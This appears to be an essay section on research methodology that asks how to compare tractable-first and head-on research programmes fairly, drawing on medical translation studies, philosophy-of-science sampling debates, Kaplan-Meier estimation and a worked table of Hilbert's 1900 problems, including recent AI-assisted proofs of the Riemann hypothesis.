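In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) searched six leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983 and found 101 papers that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They then followed each promise forward to October 2002 to see what had become of it, including whether anyone had tested it in a randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance.

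| Stage reached by October 2002 | Number | Share of the 101 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% |
| Widely used for its licensed purpose | 1 | 1% |

A historian who started in 2002 from the one widely used treatment would have traced it back to a promising paper in a leading journal. She could truthfully have written that basic science led to an important treatment, but her account would have left out the other 100 papers.

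The success rate also depends heavily on how success is defined. Counting every favourable trial as a success gives a rate of 19%, nearly twenty times the rate for wide use. A favourable trial is measurable progress, much like a good result on a tractable subproblem, but only five of the 19 findings with favourable trials led to a licensed treatment. Alignment researchers would have a similar choice between counting successful experiments and counting methods that developers rely on in their most capable systems.

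The number of papers is small, especially at the last stage. With one success in 101, the rate for similar promises could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 5%. The low rate also does not contradict Comroe and Dripps, who found that 40% of the papers behind successful treatments were written without a medical aim, whereas all 101 of the later papers promised a medical use. Successful treatments could depend heavily on basic research even if hardly any basic papers lead to one.

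Industry involvement was the strongest predictor of whether a finding reached human testing. Findings from papers with an author in industry reached it about eight times as fast, although the uncertainty range was three to 19 times. Companies may have joined the projects that already looked most likely to work, and they could also afford trials that a university laboratory could not, so this result is weak grounds for advising scientists to find a company to work with.

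### Stroke treatments and lampposts

Stroke research is a larger example. When a clot cuts off blood to part of the brain, the tissue there begins to die. Researchers can cause similar damage in rats and measure how far a drug reduces it. By 2006, Victoria O'Collins and colleagues had collected 1,026 experimental treatments and compared the 114 that researchers had tested in people with the 912 that they had not.

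Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, reports that the drugs researchers went on to test in people had reduced the damage in animals by about as much as the drugs they didn't. If researchers had been picking the best candidates, the drugs they tested in people should have done better. He concluded that they had not chosen rationally which drugs to take further. That is a little too strong, because they may have had other good reasons for their choices, such as safety or the ease of giving a drug quickly. But the result suggests that the amount of measured progress in animals had little influence on which drugs were tested in people.

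Shrinking strokes in rats is a good example of a tractable subproblem because researchers could make progress on it repeatedly and publish each result. The comparison does not show whether the drugs that did best in rats were also the best in people, since nobody had tried most of them in people. It also depends on published experiments, and laboratories are less likely to publish results for drugs that did nothing.

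Ioannidis also uses the streetlight joke. He thinks scientists often move to a new topic because a new technique has become available, not because they have good reason to expect an answer there, and he compares this to searching under whichever lamppost has just lit up. Some fields may contain nothing to find. Researchers in them would still report discoveries, but the size of the reported effects would measure only the bias in their methods.

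One of his examples is a gene that affects how the body responds to vitamin D. In 1994 *Nature* announced on its cover that variants of this gene could explain 75% of the genetic differences in people's bone density. More than 100 studies followed, most of them small, and several pooled analyses supported a link. A later study, about 100 times the size of the original, found that the variants explained less than 1%.

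A promising finding can therefore fail because it was never true. If that happened to many of the 101 papers, the 1% rate is better evidence about how unreliable the results were than about whether true results on easier problems lead to solutions of harder ones. This is less of a danger for a mathematician working on circuit lower bounds, because her theorems remain true even if they never lead to a proof that P ≠ NP. Alignment research could have either problem, since it includes experiments that may not replicate as well as theorems that may turn out to be unimportant.

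### What the forward studies leave out

Neither the 101 papers nor the stroke drugs had a comparison group of programmes that tackled the main problem directly, so the 1% does not by itself count against working on tractable subproblems first. Some of the 101 papers may not even be examples of that strategy, since they may report work on what doctors considered the core of the disease.

Follow-up lasted between 19 and 23 years, depending on when a paper came out. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found that if nobody had published a human study within 10 to 12 years, later testing was unlikely, so longer follow-up would probably not have added many trials. But it might have added licences and wider use among the 27 findings that had already reached a trial. Other fields can be much slower. A researcher who followed Rosenblatt's perceptron for twenty years would have stopped in the late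 1970s and recorded a failure.

Forward tracing can also miss success that comes by another route. A paper on a possible cancer drug may have introduced a laboratory method that other people later used to treat diabetes. A researcher who checks only whether the drug reached patients will record a failure, whereas someone tracing the diabetes treatment backwards might find the paper and credit it. This problem led Isenson to start from the weapons.

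Finally, authors can write that a finding might lead to a new treatment without having a research programme to develop it. Adding that sentence is easy, and they have a reason to do so when they want a leading journal to publish their work. Some of the 101 laboratories may never have tried to develop the idea. Others may have dropped it after a year for a better approach to the same disease and succeeded with that. Such a laboratory would count as a failure in a study of papers, even though its research programme had reached its goal.

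## How to sample research programmes without knowing how they ended

To compare the two strategies, a historian has to follow research programmes instead of papers, and choose them by a rule that ignores how they ended. She should also make as many decisions as possible before seeing any results, because afterwards she could easily make each one in favour of the answer she expects.

### What to measure

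For each strategy, the investigator wants to know the probability that a programme solves the core of its problem within a set time of starting. She should write this down first because it is easy to confuse with similar quantities. Suppose fifty independent programmes work on one problem and each has a 2% chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A field deciding whether to back many agendas at once, as Soares would like, needs the 64%, while a researcher thinking of joining one of them needs the 2%.

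The time limit matters because almost any strategy looks good if people have three centuries to carry it out. Thirty years is an arbitrary limit, but the researcher can also give results for ten and twenty years, so that readers can use the figure that fits their deadline.

She then needs a rule for what counts as a programme. She could date its start from the first document that states both the problem and the plan. She also needs a threshold to exclude ideas that somebody mentioned once in a lecture. It would be better to use something settled at the start, such as the award of a grant or the registration of a doctoral topic. Requiring two years of work would bring survivorship bias back in. If many head-on researchers leave after a few months, like Wentworth's Alice, that requirement would remove their failures and keep the head-on programmes that were going well enough to last.

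A research programme might spend 12 years on subproblems and then attack the core problem head-on. A historian who counted the whole period as head-on work would credit that strategy with 12 years that the programme had to survive before adopting it. She should therefore classify each programme by the strategy it started with. Medical researchers similarly analyse trial patients by the group they were assigned to, whether or not the patients kept taking the drug.

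### Finding a list older than the results

The sampling frame, the complete list from which a researcher draws her cases, should date from before anyone knew the outcomes. People who compile a list afterwards tend to leave out programmes that failed. She can test a frame by asking whether the same programmes would be on it if they had ended differently.

A historian can sample from lists of open problems published before the solutions appeared. These lists also preserve an expert's description of each problem from that time. But they name problems, not programmes, so she would have to search for everyone who worked on each problem, and she would more easily find the people who succeeded.

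A funder's archive is a good place to sample from because it records who started, when, and with what plan, even for projects that produced nothing. It leaves out people who had no grant, such as Darwin, who lived on family money, and Einstein, who was working in a patent office when he published special relativity. If funders prefer early results, the archive will also contain few programmes that attacked a hard problem directly, and some applicants will have described such programmes as something more modest.

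Old review articles, in which a specialist surveys who is working on what, cover people without grants but miss newcomers and anyone who has not published.

Using two sampling frames helps because they miss different programmes. The overlap between them also gives a rough estimate of how many programmes are in neither. Suppose an archive lists 60 programmes in a field and a review article lists 40, with 20 on both lists. The review includes a third of the programmes in the archive. If it also includes a third of all programmes, there were about 120, and the two lists together name only 80 of them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking some and seeing what proportion of the next catch is marked. But the estimate for programmes would probably be too low, because prominent programmes are likely to be on both lists.

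### A random sample of theories

Philosophers of science have already argued over a random sample of this kind, in their debate about the pessimistic induction. This is the argument that scientists will probably abandon today's theories, because they have abandoned many that once worked well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes it as a challenge from history to confidence in current science. Supporters often cite a list of twelve abandoned theories that Larry Laudan published in 1981. It includes the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric.

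Moti Mizrahi objected in 2013 that Laudan had picked his theories to make a point. He searched four Oxford reference works for the word "theory", found 124 instances, and used a random number generator to choose 40. Scientists had abandoned only 15% of these, or 27% if he included theories whose status was in question.

Another philosopher liked the approach but criticised the sampling frame in a blog post, *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015). Three of the four books were dictionaries of present-day biology, chemistry and physics, where discarded theories are much less likely to appear than in a history of science. Recent theories had also had less time to run into contrary evidence. And some of the 40 theories might not be the fundamental ones that philosophers usually argue about.

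K. Brad Wray thought in 2015 that the sample was too preliminary to settle the matter and called for "a systematic collection of evidence", according to a class handout on his paper, *Pessimistic Inductions* (2022). He also pointed out that philosophers use the same name for several arguments. Laudan's is about theories, while Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to imagine the theories that later replaced their own. Counting dictionary entries hardly tests Stanford's claim, which is another reason to write down the quantity to be measured before sampling.

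Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, answered Wray with a new sample. He searched for "theory", "entity" and "posit" in two of the dictionaries and the historical companion, and drew 40 of the 1,046 entries at random. He judged that scientists still accepted 32 of them, had abandoned three (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis) and were still debating five. He defended the dictionaries by arguing that they also cover discarded ideas, and said that caloric and phlogiston had turned up in his sample. Neither is among the 40 entries he lists, however, and many of the accepted entries, such as "enzyme" and "ion", are not theories.

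Mizrahi also argued from oxygen and molecules, which scientists have accepted for more than two centuries. These examples show that some ideas last, but he hand-picked them. In an earlier paper, *Historical Inductions*, he had accused Stanford and another philosopher, Peter Vickers, of cherry-picking their cases.

Mizrahi was right that a random sample is better than a list of favourite examples. Samuel Ruhmkorff's *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* also points out that projecting the share of false theories from the past to the present is a statistical inference and needs a random sample. But random sampling cannot include anything missing from the sampling frame. A chemistry dictionary from 1780 would have been a better frame, because its editors did not know which theories would last.

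### Reading the old documents

The historian next has to record what people at the time considered the core of each problem, using the dated statements described earlier. *Three epistemological desiderata for HPS practitioners* (Cañas 2025), an essay on how philosophers can use history as evidence, discusses a dispute over caloric that shows why she should not rely on one quotation.

Stathis Psillos, a philosopher who defends belief in successful theories, argued that the chemists who used caloric had not really been committed to it. He quoted a 1783 work in which Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace said that their methods of measuring heat did not depend on what heat was. Stanford replied that Lavoisier and Laplace were trying to reach readers on both sides of the question, and that later in the work they explained particular phenomena by treating heat as a substance. Cañas thinks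 Stanford had the better case because he used more of the texts and considered who they were written for. Grant applications need the same care, because an applicant may describe a subproblem to a funder as the key to everything and to a colleague as a convenient place to start.

Later historians can also misidentify a programme's core problem. Lakatos and Elie Zahar held that Copernicus was responding to the decline of Ptolemy's astronomy, including its use of the equant, which broke the rule that heavenly bodies move uniformly in circles. More recent historians think he was mainly trying to work out the order of the planets. Someone who used the older account would assign Copernicus the wrong core problem.

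Cañas also gives conditions under which case studies can support general claims. The history should be independent of the claim it supports, which Lakatos partly achieved by using historians who had no theory of scientific method to defend. He also used Kuhn's history of Copernicus against a theory Kuhn did not hold. For the streetlight dispute, the best histories would come from people with no view on it. Failing that, an account of a head-on success is more convincing if its author favours tractable-first work. Historians should also study the past on its own terms. These conditions do not replace a fair sample, because an author could satisfy them with five excellent case studies that all happened to fit the argument.

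Once the historian has prepared the documents, other people should classify the programmes' strategies without knowing the outcomes. She can give these coders only documents from each programme's first two years, with the names removed. They will still recognise some programmes, such as the Wright brothers', so she should ask which ones they recognised and check whether the results change when those are excluded. The coders also need a category for mixed strategies such as the Wrights', which they would otherwise classify according to their own sympathies.

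Two people should code each programme independently, and the researcher should allow for agreement by chance. If both coders label 80% of programmes tractable-first at random, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 84%, their agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect, which would suggest that the definitions are too vague.

### Grading the outcomes

A simple choice between success and failure would hide what the dispute is about. The historian should at least distinguish these outcomes:

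- The programme solved the core, as people had described it at the start.
- It solved one or more subproblems, but the core is still open.
- It produced no lasting progress on either.
- Another programme solved the core first.
- People stopped asking the question.

The 1980s work on circuits belongs in the second group because its theorems did not settle whether P equals NP. Combining the first two groups would make tractable-first work look good almost by definition, since researchers choose subproblems they can solve. How outcomes are graded can matter a great deal, as it did for the 101 medical promises.

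One group should code the programmes' strategies and another should grade their outcomes. Someone who has just labelled a programme's strategy as head-on may be more generous in judging whether it reached the core of the problem.

### Programmes that have not finished

Even a fair sample will contain many young programmes. Mizrahi quotes an estimate by the philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach that half of all scientific work dates from the last 15 to 20 years. Statisticians call a case censored if observation ends before they know its outcome.

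Suppose the historian has ten programmes and wants to estimate the share that succeed within thirty years. Two solve their core problem in year 10. Four others began twenty years before her study ends and are still running, so she cannot follow them beyond year 20. The remaining four began earlier, and one of them has succeeded by year 30.

| How she treats the four she cannot follow | Calculation | Solved by year 30 |
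|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 3/10 | 30% |
| Leaves them out | 3/6 | 50% |
| Uses the Kaplan-Meier method | 1 − (8/10 × 3/4) | 40% |

The 30% estimate is too pessimistic because some of the four could still succeed in the next ten years, but 50% is too optimistic given that each has already gone twenty years without success.

The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive, includes each programme for as long as it can be observed. Ten programmes were running before year 10 and eight remained unsolved after it, so the unsolved share falls to 80%. Four programmes are still under observation just before year 30, and three of them remain unsolved after it. The unsolved share therefore falls to three quarters of 80%, or 60%, so 40% have succeeded. In effect, the method assumes that the four programmes observed only until year 20 will do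 as well after that as the four observed for longer. One of those four would then succeed, bringing the total to four successes out of ten.

Newer programmes may succeed at a different rate from older ones, since they might have faster computers or be working on problems the older ones found too hard. The true share could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the four newer programmes succeeds by year 30, to 70%, if all of them do. A larger sample would reduce the error due to chance, but it would not correct for a real difference between old and new programmes.

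### Programmes that people gave up

Abandoned programmes need different treatment. Suppose the researchers in those four programmes had given up in year 20. The historian would then know that these programmes did not succeed by year 30, and the right answer would be three out of ten, or 30%. If she treated them as censored, the Kaplan-Meier method would still give 40%, which includes a success they could no longer have.

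If two programmes had given up and two were still running, she would expect the two still running to add half a success between them, for a total of 3.5 out of ten, or 35%. Statisticians call giving up a competing risk because it prevents the outcome they are studying, and they have standard methods for handling it in larger samples. A rival's success is also a competing risk if it leads the programme to stop.

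This affects the comparison because people may abandon one strategy sooner than the other. If most of those who leave early are head-on researchers like Alice, treating them as censored would remove most head-on failures from the calculation and leave the few who stayed, who probably had the best prospects.

A researcher who is determined not to give up may want to know how abandoned programmes would have ended if people had continued. The history of neural networks suggests that a few would have succeeded. But people usually quit when a programme's prospects look poor, so the programmes that continued are a bad guide to how the abandoned ones would have ended. The researcher can at least record when people quit and what reasons they gave.

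### When one strategy gets the harder problems

In the imaginary science with 1,000 programmes, head-on work succeeded twice as often as tractable-first work, but that does not show that the strategy caused the difference. Suppose the historian divides the same programmes by how hard their problems were.

| | Tractable-first | Head-on |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problems | 21 of 100 (21%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
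| Harder problems | 24 of 800 (3%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| All problems | 45 of 900 (5%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

Tractable-first work now does slightly better on both harder and easier problems. It does worse overall only because eight in nine tractable-first programmes took on a harder problem, compared with half of the head-on ones. Difficulty is a confounder, meaning it affects the outcome and is also correlated with the choice of strategy.

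In real science, the bias could make direct work on the core problem look better or worse than it is. It looks better if people attack the core when it seems within reach and fall back on subproblems when it does not, as in the table. But people may also attack the core because they can find no tractable part, and direct work then looks worse because it is tried on the hardest problems.

The historian can reduce this bias by using difficulty ratings made at the time, such as those in review articles. She should not use the number of years a problem took to solve, because that depends partly on the strategies people tried. Comparing programmes that worked on the same problem would be better still, although this would exclude problems on which everyone used the same strategy.

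Researchers also differ in ability, and if unusually able ones prefer to tackle a problem directly, their ability accounts for part of that strategy's success. Only a funder that assigned strategies at random could rule this out, and most researchers would refuse to work that way.

### Which past programmes should count

The historian will have many success rates, and someone has to decide which applies to a new programme. Suppose the new programme is theoretical work in a field less than twenty years old. In her sample, 12 of the 60 theoretical programmes succeeded (20%), but only 2 of the 40 programmes in young fields did (5%). Three programmes were both theoretical and in a young field, and none succeeded. These three are the closest match, but they are too few to give a reliable rate, because all three would fail one time in eight even if the true success rate were 50%.

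This is the reference class problem. The new programme belongs to several classes with different success rates, and the narrower she makes the class, the fewer cases she has. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that accounts of probability other than frequentism also face versions of this problem if they are to guide our expectations. He took conditional probability to be fundamental, so the programme has one probability of success given that it is theoretical and another given that its field is young. Both can be correct, but the researcher still has to decide which one to act on.

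Someone deciding about a single research programme cannot settle a disagreement between models the way an insurer can. If two of an insurer's models disagree about thousands of customers, the insurer can wait to see what happens to those customers and then correct whichever model was wrong.

A historian can keep people from choosing the reference class that suits them by naming several reasonable classes before seeing the outcomes and reporting the results for all of them. The relative success of two strategies may also vary less between classes than their individual success rates do. If head-on work succeeds about twice as often as work on tractable subproblems in mathematics, in biology and in young fields, readers can learn something from that without knowing which class is best. If it does better in some classes and worse in others, there may be no general answer about which strategy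 works better.

### Whether anyone can count programmes like patients

Some philosophers would object that this approach treats research programmes as comparable cases, like patients with the same disease. *Thinking through Historical Cases*, a post on a University of Turku blog that builds on Bolinska and Martin's work, takes this worry seriously. Scientific concepts, methods and standards change so much that earlier periods may have had no science in our sense. Anyone who replies that past episodes are similar enough can then find support for almost any theory, and dismiss a counterexample as not similar enough.

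An eligibility rule removes much of the historian's freedom to pick cases that suit her argument, because she has to say which programmes are similar enough to compare before she knows which side they will help. The rule may still be bad, but others can see it and try a different one. Research programmes differ a great deal, but so do patients, and medical researchers still learn from them by comparing groups.

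Cañas also argues that history conflicts with general claims about science mainly when those claims are supposed to hold everywhere and always. A claim about mathematics after 1900, or about laboratories that depended on short grants, allows for science to change. Anyone who applies it to another field then has to argue that the two are alike in the ways that matter.

The objection also counts at least as much against the lists of examples it might seem to protect. If programmes are too different to count, then Darwin, Einstein and the steam engine are too different to support general advice about strategy. The Turku post makes a similar point about single case studies. To show that a factor caused an outcome, a historian usually has to compare many similar cases, which is hard if no two cases are alike.

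One patient's recovery usually has little effect on another's, but research programmes on the same problem can affect each other's outcomes. When one group solves the problem, its rivals stop, and a new technique can help twenty groups at once. The historian should treat programmes on the same problem as a cluster, because twenty that all succeeded thanks to one new instrument are not much more informative than one.

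She may also have trouble finding enough cases. She would need about 430 independent programmes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 5% and 10%. With 40 of each, she would expect two successes from one strategy and four from the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A sample of that size would reliably reveal only a very large difference, such as 5% against 30%.

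## A worked sample: Hilbert's problem list of 1900

This sample is far too small to compare two strategies, but it can show where the sampling procedure runs into trouble. In August 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert gave a lecture in Paris on problems he hoped mathematicians would solve in the coming century. He presented ten there and soon published a list of 23. All were open, so he could not have chosen them by their outcomes. The list can show what became of each problem and what helped to solve it, but not how often research programmes succeed.

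### How Hilbert chose his problems

Hilbert said in his lecture, *Mathematical Problems* (reprinted in English in 2000), that a good problem should be clear, easy to grasp, and "difficult in order to entice us, yet not completely inaccessible". He took his examples from several branches of mathematics, called the selection tentative, and admitted that it is often impossible to judge a problem's value in advance.

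Hilbert's list was not selected by how the problems turned out, but it still reflects his judgment of which ones looked promising. He left out problems he thought hopeless or dull, and even some he admired. For example, he praised Fermat's Last Theorem in the lecture but did not put it on the list.

### The rule and the table

A problem stays in the sample if Hilbert asked for a proof or disproof of a definite statement, or for a specific object or procedure. It is excluded if he asked mathematicians to develop a subject or put it on firm foundations, or left them to decide what would count as a solution. This rule excludes the fourth problem (study the geometries in which straight lines are shortest), the sixth (find axioms for physics), the fifteenth (make Schubert's methods of counting geometric figures rigorous), the twentieth (show that certain equations have solutions, if necessary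 by changing what "solution" means) and the twenty-third (develop the calculus of variations).

The table covers the other 18 problems. The coding is an illustration made for this text with the outcomes already known; a real study would need coders who don't know the outcomes. A question mark after an outcome means it depends on how one reads the problem. "Part solved" means mathematicians have fully answered one of the separate questions Hilbert asked. The last column records whether a solved special case or weaker version was a step towards the answer.

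| No. | Question | Outcome | Year | Was an easier version a step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is there a size of infinity between the whole numbers and the real numbers? | Solved? (the usual axioms cannot decide) | 1963 | Yes |
| 2 | Are the axioms of arithmetic free of contradiction? | Disputed | 1931 or 1936 | Doubtful |
| 3 | Do some pyramids of equal base and height resist being cut into matching pieces? | Solved (yes) | 1902 | Doubtful |
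| 5 | Can the theory of continuous groups do without assuming smoothness? | Solved? | 1952 | Yes |
| 7 | Are certain powers, such as 2^√2, always transcendental? | Solved (yes) | 1934 | Yes |
| 8 | Riemann hypothesis, Goldbach's conjecture, twin primes | Part solved | 2026 | Doubtful |
| 9 | What is the general reciprocity law for number fields? | Solved? | 1927 | Yes |
| 10 | Can one procedure tell whether any polynomial equation has whole-number solutions? | Solved (no) | 1970 | Yes |
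| 11 | When do quadratic equations have solutions in a given number field? | Part solved | 1924 | Yes |
| 12 | Which functions generate the abelian extensions of any number field? | Open? | – | – |
| 13 | Does solving seventh-degree equations need functions of three variables? | Disputed | 1957 | Yes |
| 14 | Are certain systems of polynomials always finitely generated? | Solved (no) | 1959 | Doubtful |
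| 16 | How can the ovals of a curve lie, and how many limit cycles can an equation have? | Open | – | – |
| 17 | Is every polynomial that is never negative a sum of squares of fractions? | Solved (yes) | 1927 | No |
| 18 | Crystal symmetries, tilings and the densest packing of solids | Solved? | 1998 | Doubtful |
| 19 | Do regular variational problems always have analytic solutions? | Solved (yes) | 1957 | Yes |
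| 21 | Do linear differential equations with any prescribed monodromy exist? | Solved? (no) | 1989 | Doubtful |
| 22 | Can functions of one variable describe every analytic relation between two? | Solved? | 1907 | Yes |

The outcomes are those known at the end of 2025, except for the eighth problem. Some rows may need updating because OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that nobody had independently verified many of the results, and Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* reports that some of the papers were later corrected or withdrawn.

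Several of the question marks come from Hilbert's wording. In the eighteenth problem, he mentioned the densest packing of regular tetrahedra as well as spheres, but Thomas Hales's 1998 proof covers only spheres. The first problem is easier to count as solved, because Hilbert said in the lecture that a proof of impossibility can settle a question. For the second, Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, and Gerhard Gentzen proved it consistent in 1936 using a principle from outside arithmetic. Mathematicians still disagree about whether either result is what Hilbert wanted.

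The twenty-first problem shows that even a "solved" label can change. Josip Plemelj published a positive answer in 1908, and mathematicians accepted it for about seventy years. Then they noticed a gap in his proof, and in 1989 Andrei Bolibruch found counterexamples to the stricter version of the question. A historian who coded this row in 1970 would have confidently recorded the wrong answer.

### Special cases that led to the answer

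The seventh problem is about algebraic numbers, which are solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. For example, √2 solves x² = 2. Numbers that solve no such equation, such as π, are transcendental. Hilbert asked whether aᵇ is always transcendental when a and b are algebraic, a is not 0 or 1, and b is irrational. Two of his examples were 2^√2 and e^π, which has the form aᵇ because it is a value of (−1)^(−i), where i is the square root of −1.

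Hilbert's seventh problem asked for a proof that aᵇ is transcendental when a is algebraic and not 0 or 1, and b is algebraic and irrational. In 1929 Alexander Gelfond proved this for values of b that solve a quadratic equation and are not real, which covered e^π. A year later Rodion Kuzmin adapted the method to real solutions of quadratic equations, which covered 2^√2. These special cases brought Gelfond close to the general result, but the method did not extend to other values of b. In 1934 he and Theodor Schneider independently proved it with a new idea. They assumed that aᵇ was algebraic, built a function with a very large number of zeros, and derived a contradiction.

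Carl Ludwig Siegel later recalled a lecture from around 1920 in which Hilbert said that he might live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, but that nobody in the room would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental. If Siegel remembered correctly, Hilbert had the order wrong. This makes it hard to compare strategies fairly using difficulty ratings from the time, because even a leading expert's rating can be badly wrong.

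The tenth problem is to find a procedure that can tell whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1961 Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson proved that no such procedure exists for a wider class of equations, in which unknowns may also appear as exponents, as in 2ˣ + y² = z. This was a weaker result than the one they wanted, because it is easier to show that no procedure can handle every equation when the class is wider.

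Robinson had already shown that the exponents could be replaced using a polynomial equation whose solutions grow at a roughly exponential rate. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof by finding such an equation using the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ..., where each is the sum of the two before it).

The logician Georg Kreisel reviewed the 1961 paper and thought its connection to Hilbert's problem was superficial. His objection was very like the streetlight critique, and people retell it because the 1970 result proved him wrong. Nobody has collected the reviews that were equally dismissive of a weaker result and turned out to be right.

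Other mathematicians had been solving special cases of the tenth problem by finding procedures for particular kinds of equation. In 1968, for example, Alan Baker showed how to find all the solutions to a large class of equations with two unknowns. That was a major achievement, but it could not have been a step towards a general procedure, because none exists.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The eighth problem includes the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Riemann expected all the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, to have real part ½ and so lie on a single line in the complex plane.

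Mathematicians made measurable progress for a century. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros of the zeta function are on the critical line, and Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that a positive fraction of them are. Norman Levinson raised the fraction to more than a third in 1974, and Brian Conrey raised it to more than two fifths in 1989. Others checked trillions of zeros by computer. But the fraction hardly moved after 1989, and nobody could rule out zeros whose real part was arbitrarily close to 1.

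Howlett (2026), in *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery*, reported that hardly anyone was working on the problem in May 2026. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told him that "nothing is happening", and James Maynard of Oxford said he had no good idea how to start.

The October release from OpenAI included a proof that no zero has a real part above ⅞. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had expected such a result to need new concepts, but the proof combined ideas they already knew. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

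A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified that the code was valid and that it proved the right statement. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own checks found no errors in the original or in a version of about 76,000 lines that appeared five days later. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute accepted the historic importance of the announcement but expected that reaching a rigorous human understanding of the proof would be arduous. The institute has not yet recognised the problem as solved because the conditions for its million-dollar prize include publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* explains.

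In 1900 Hilbert required a solution to consist of a finite number of logical steps from exactly stated assumptions. The Lean proof meets that standard, so the table counts the hypothesis as proved. The row is still marked "part solved" because the proof does not settle Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) or whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

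It is much harder to say whether an easier version was a step toward the announced proof. Alpöge adapted Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an easier counterpart to the Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He also wrote that one of the lesser results in OpenAI's release looked to him like a weak form of Stepanov's argument. This is evidence that the easier version was a step. But the century of results on how many zeros are on the line may have contributed little. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines a proof in which the hard part is a bound on certain sums over prime numbers and the remainder is fairly standard analysis.

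A historian would be unwise to settle this now, because people can't say which earlier results the proof needed until they understand it. Rubinstein's draft explanation for human readers is 265 pages long and still assumes thirteen hypotheses, and Alpöge admits that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

There was at least one other attempt. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking the draft. A historian who had relied on the experts quoted in May would have missed Masullo's programme, and if his draft turns out to contain a serious error, few people may ever hear about the failure.

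### The thirteenth problem

Mathematicians can reduce the general equation of the seventh degree to one with three coefficients that vary:

x⁷ + ax³ + bx² + cx + 1 = 0

Its solution x is then a function of a, b and c. Hilbert asked for a proof that nobody could build this function by combining continuous functions of only two variables. We can build a + b + c this way, even though it depends on three numbers, by adding a and b and then adding c to the result.

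In 1956 Andrei Kolmogorov showed that every continuous function of four or more variables can be built from continuous functions of three. The next year his student Vladimir Arnold reduced three to two, which proved Hilbert's expectation wrong. Kolmogorov's weaker result was a step towards Arnold's.

But some mathematicians think this didn't answer Hilbert's question. They think Hilbert was asking whether algebraic functions of two variables, meaning those defined by polynomial equations, are enough. The solution of a polynomial equation is itself an algebraic function, whereas the functions in the Kolmogorov and Arnold construction can be extremely irregular. Nobody knows the answer to the algebraic version of the question.

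Dated statements support both readings. The problem as published in 1900 uses the word "continuous", which favours counting it as solved in 1957. But Hilbert considered algebraic functions when he returned to the subject in a 1927 paper, thirty years before Arnold's proof, so the algebraic reading is not just an excuse made up after an unexpected answer. If that reading is correct, the thirteenth problem belongs with the stalled programmes, because mathematicians solved a tractable version and the core is still open.

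### What the table shows

Mathematicians have solved 12 of the 18 problems, or six if we exclude the doubtful outcomes. Only four of the 12 solutions came within 30 years (problems 3, 9, 17 and 22), and seven took more than 50.

An easier version of the problem was a step towards seven of the 12 solutions, but not towards an eighth. The other four cases are doubtful, so the share is between 58% and 92%. Among the six problems with firm outcomes, it is between three and five out of six.

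These figures may overstate the value of working on special cases, because a row gets a "yes" if even one special case helped. Suppose mathematicians solve ten special cases of a problem, and each has an independent one in ten chance of helping them reach the full answer. The chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Most rows could then have a "yes" even though nine in ten special cases did not help.

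The history of these problems does include many partial results that led nowhere, at least as far as Hilbert's question was concerned. Baker's work on the tenth problem is one example, and the counts of zeros on Riemann's line may be another. There are more:

- For the first problem, mathematicians proved that there is no intermediate size among increasingly complicated kinds of set. The final answer came from Gödel and Paul Cohen, who used quite different methods to study what the axioms can prove.
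- For the fourteenth, they proved finiteness in many special cases before Masayoshi Nagata found a case where it fails.
- For the sixteenth, two Soviet mathematicians announced in the 1950s that a certain type of equation has at most three limit cycles (closed loops that nearby solutions spiral towards or away from). They later withdrew the proof, and in 1979 others found examples with four.
- For the seventeenth, Hilbert himself had proved the case of two variables in 1893. Emil Artin's general proof came from a new theory of ordered number systems instead.

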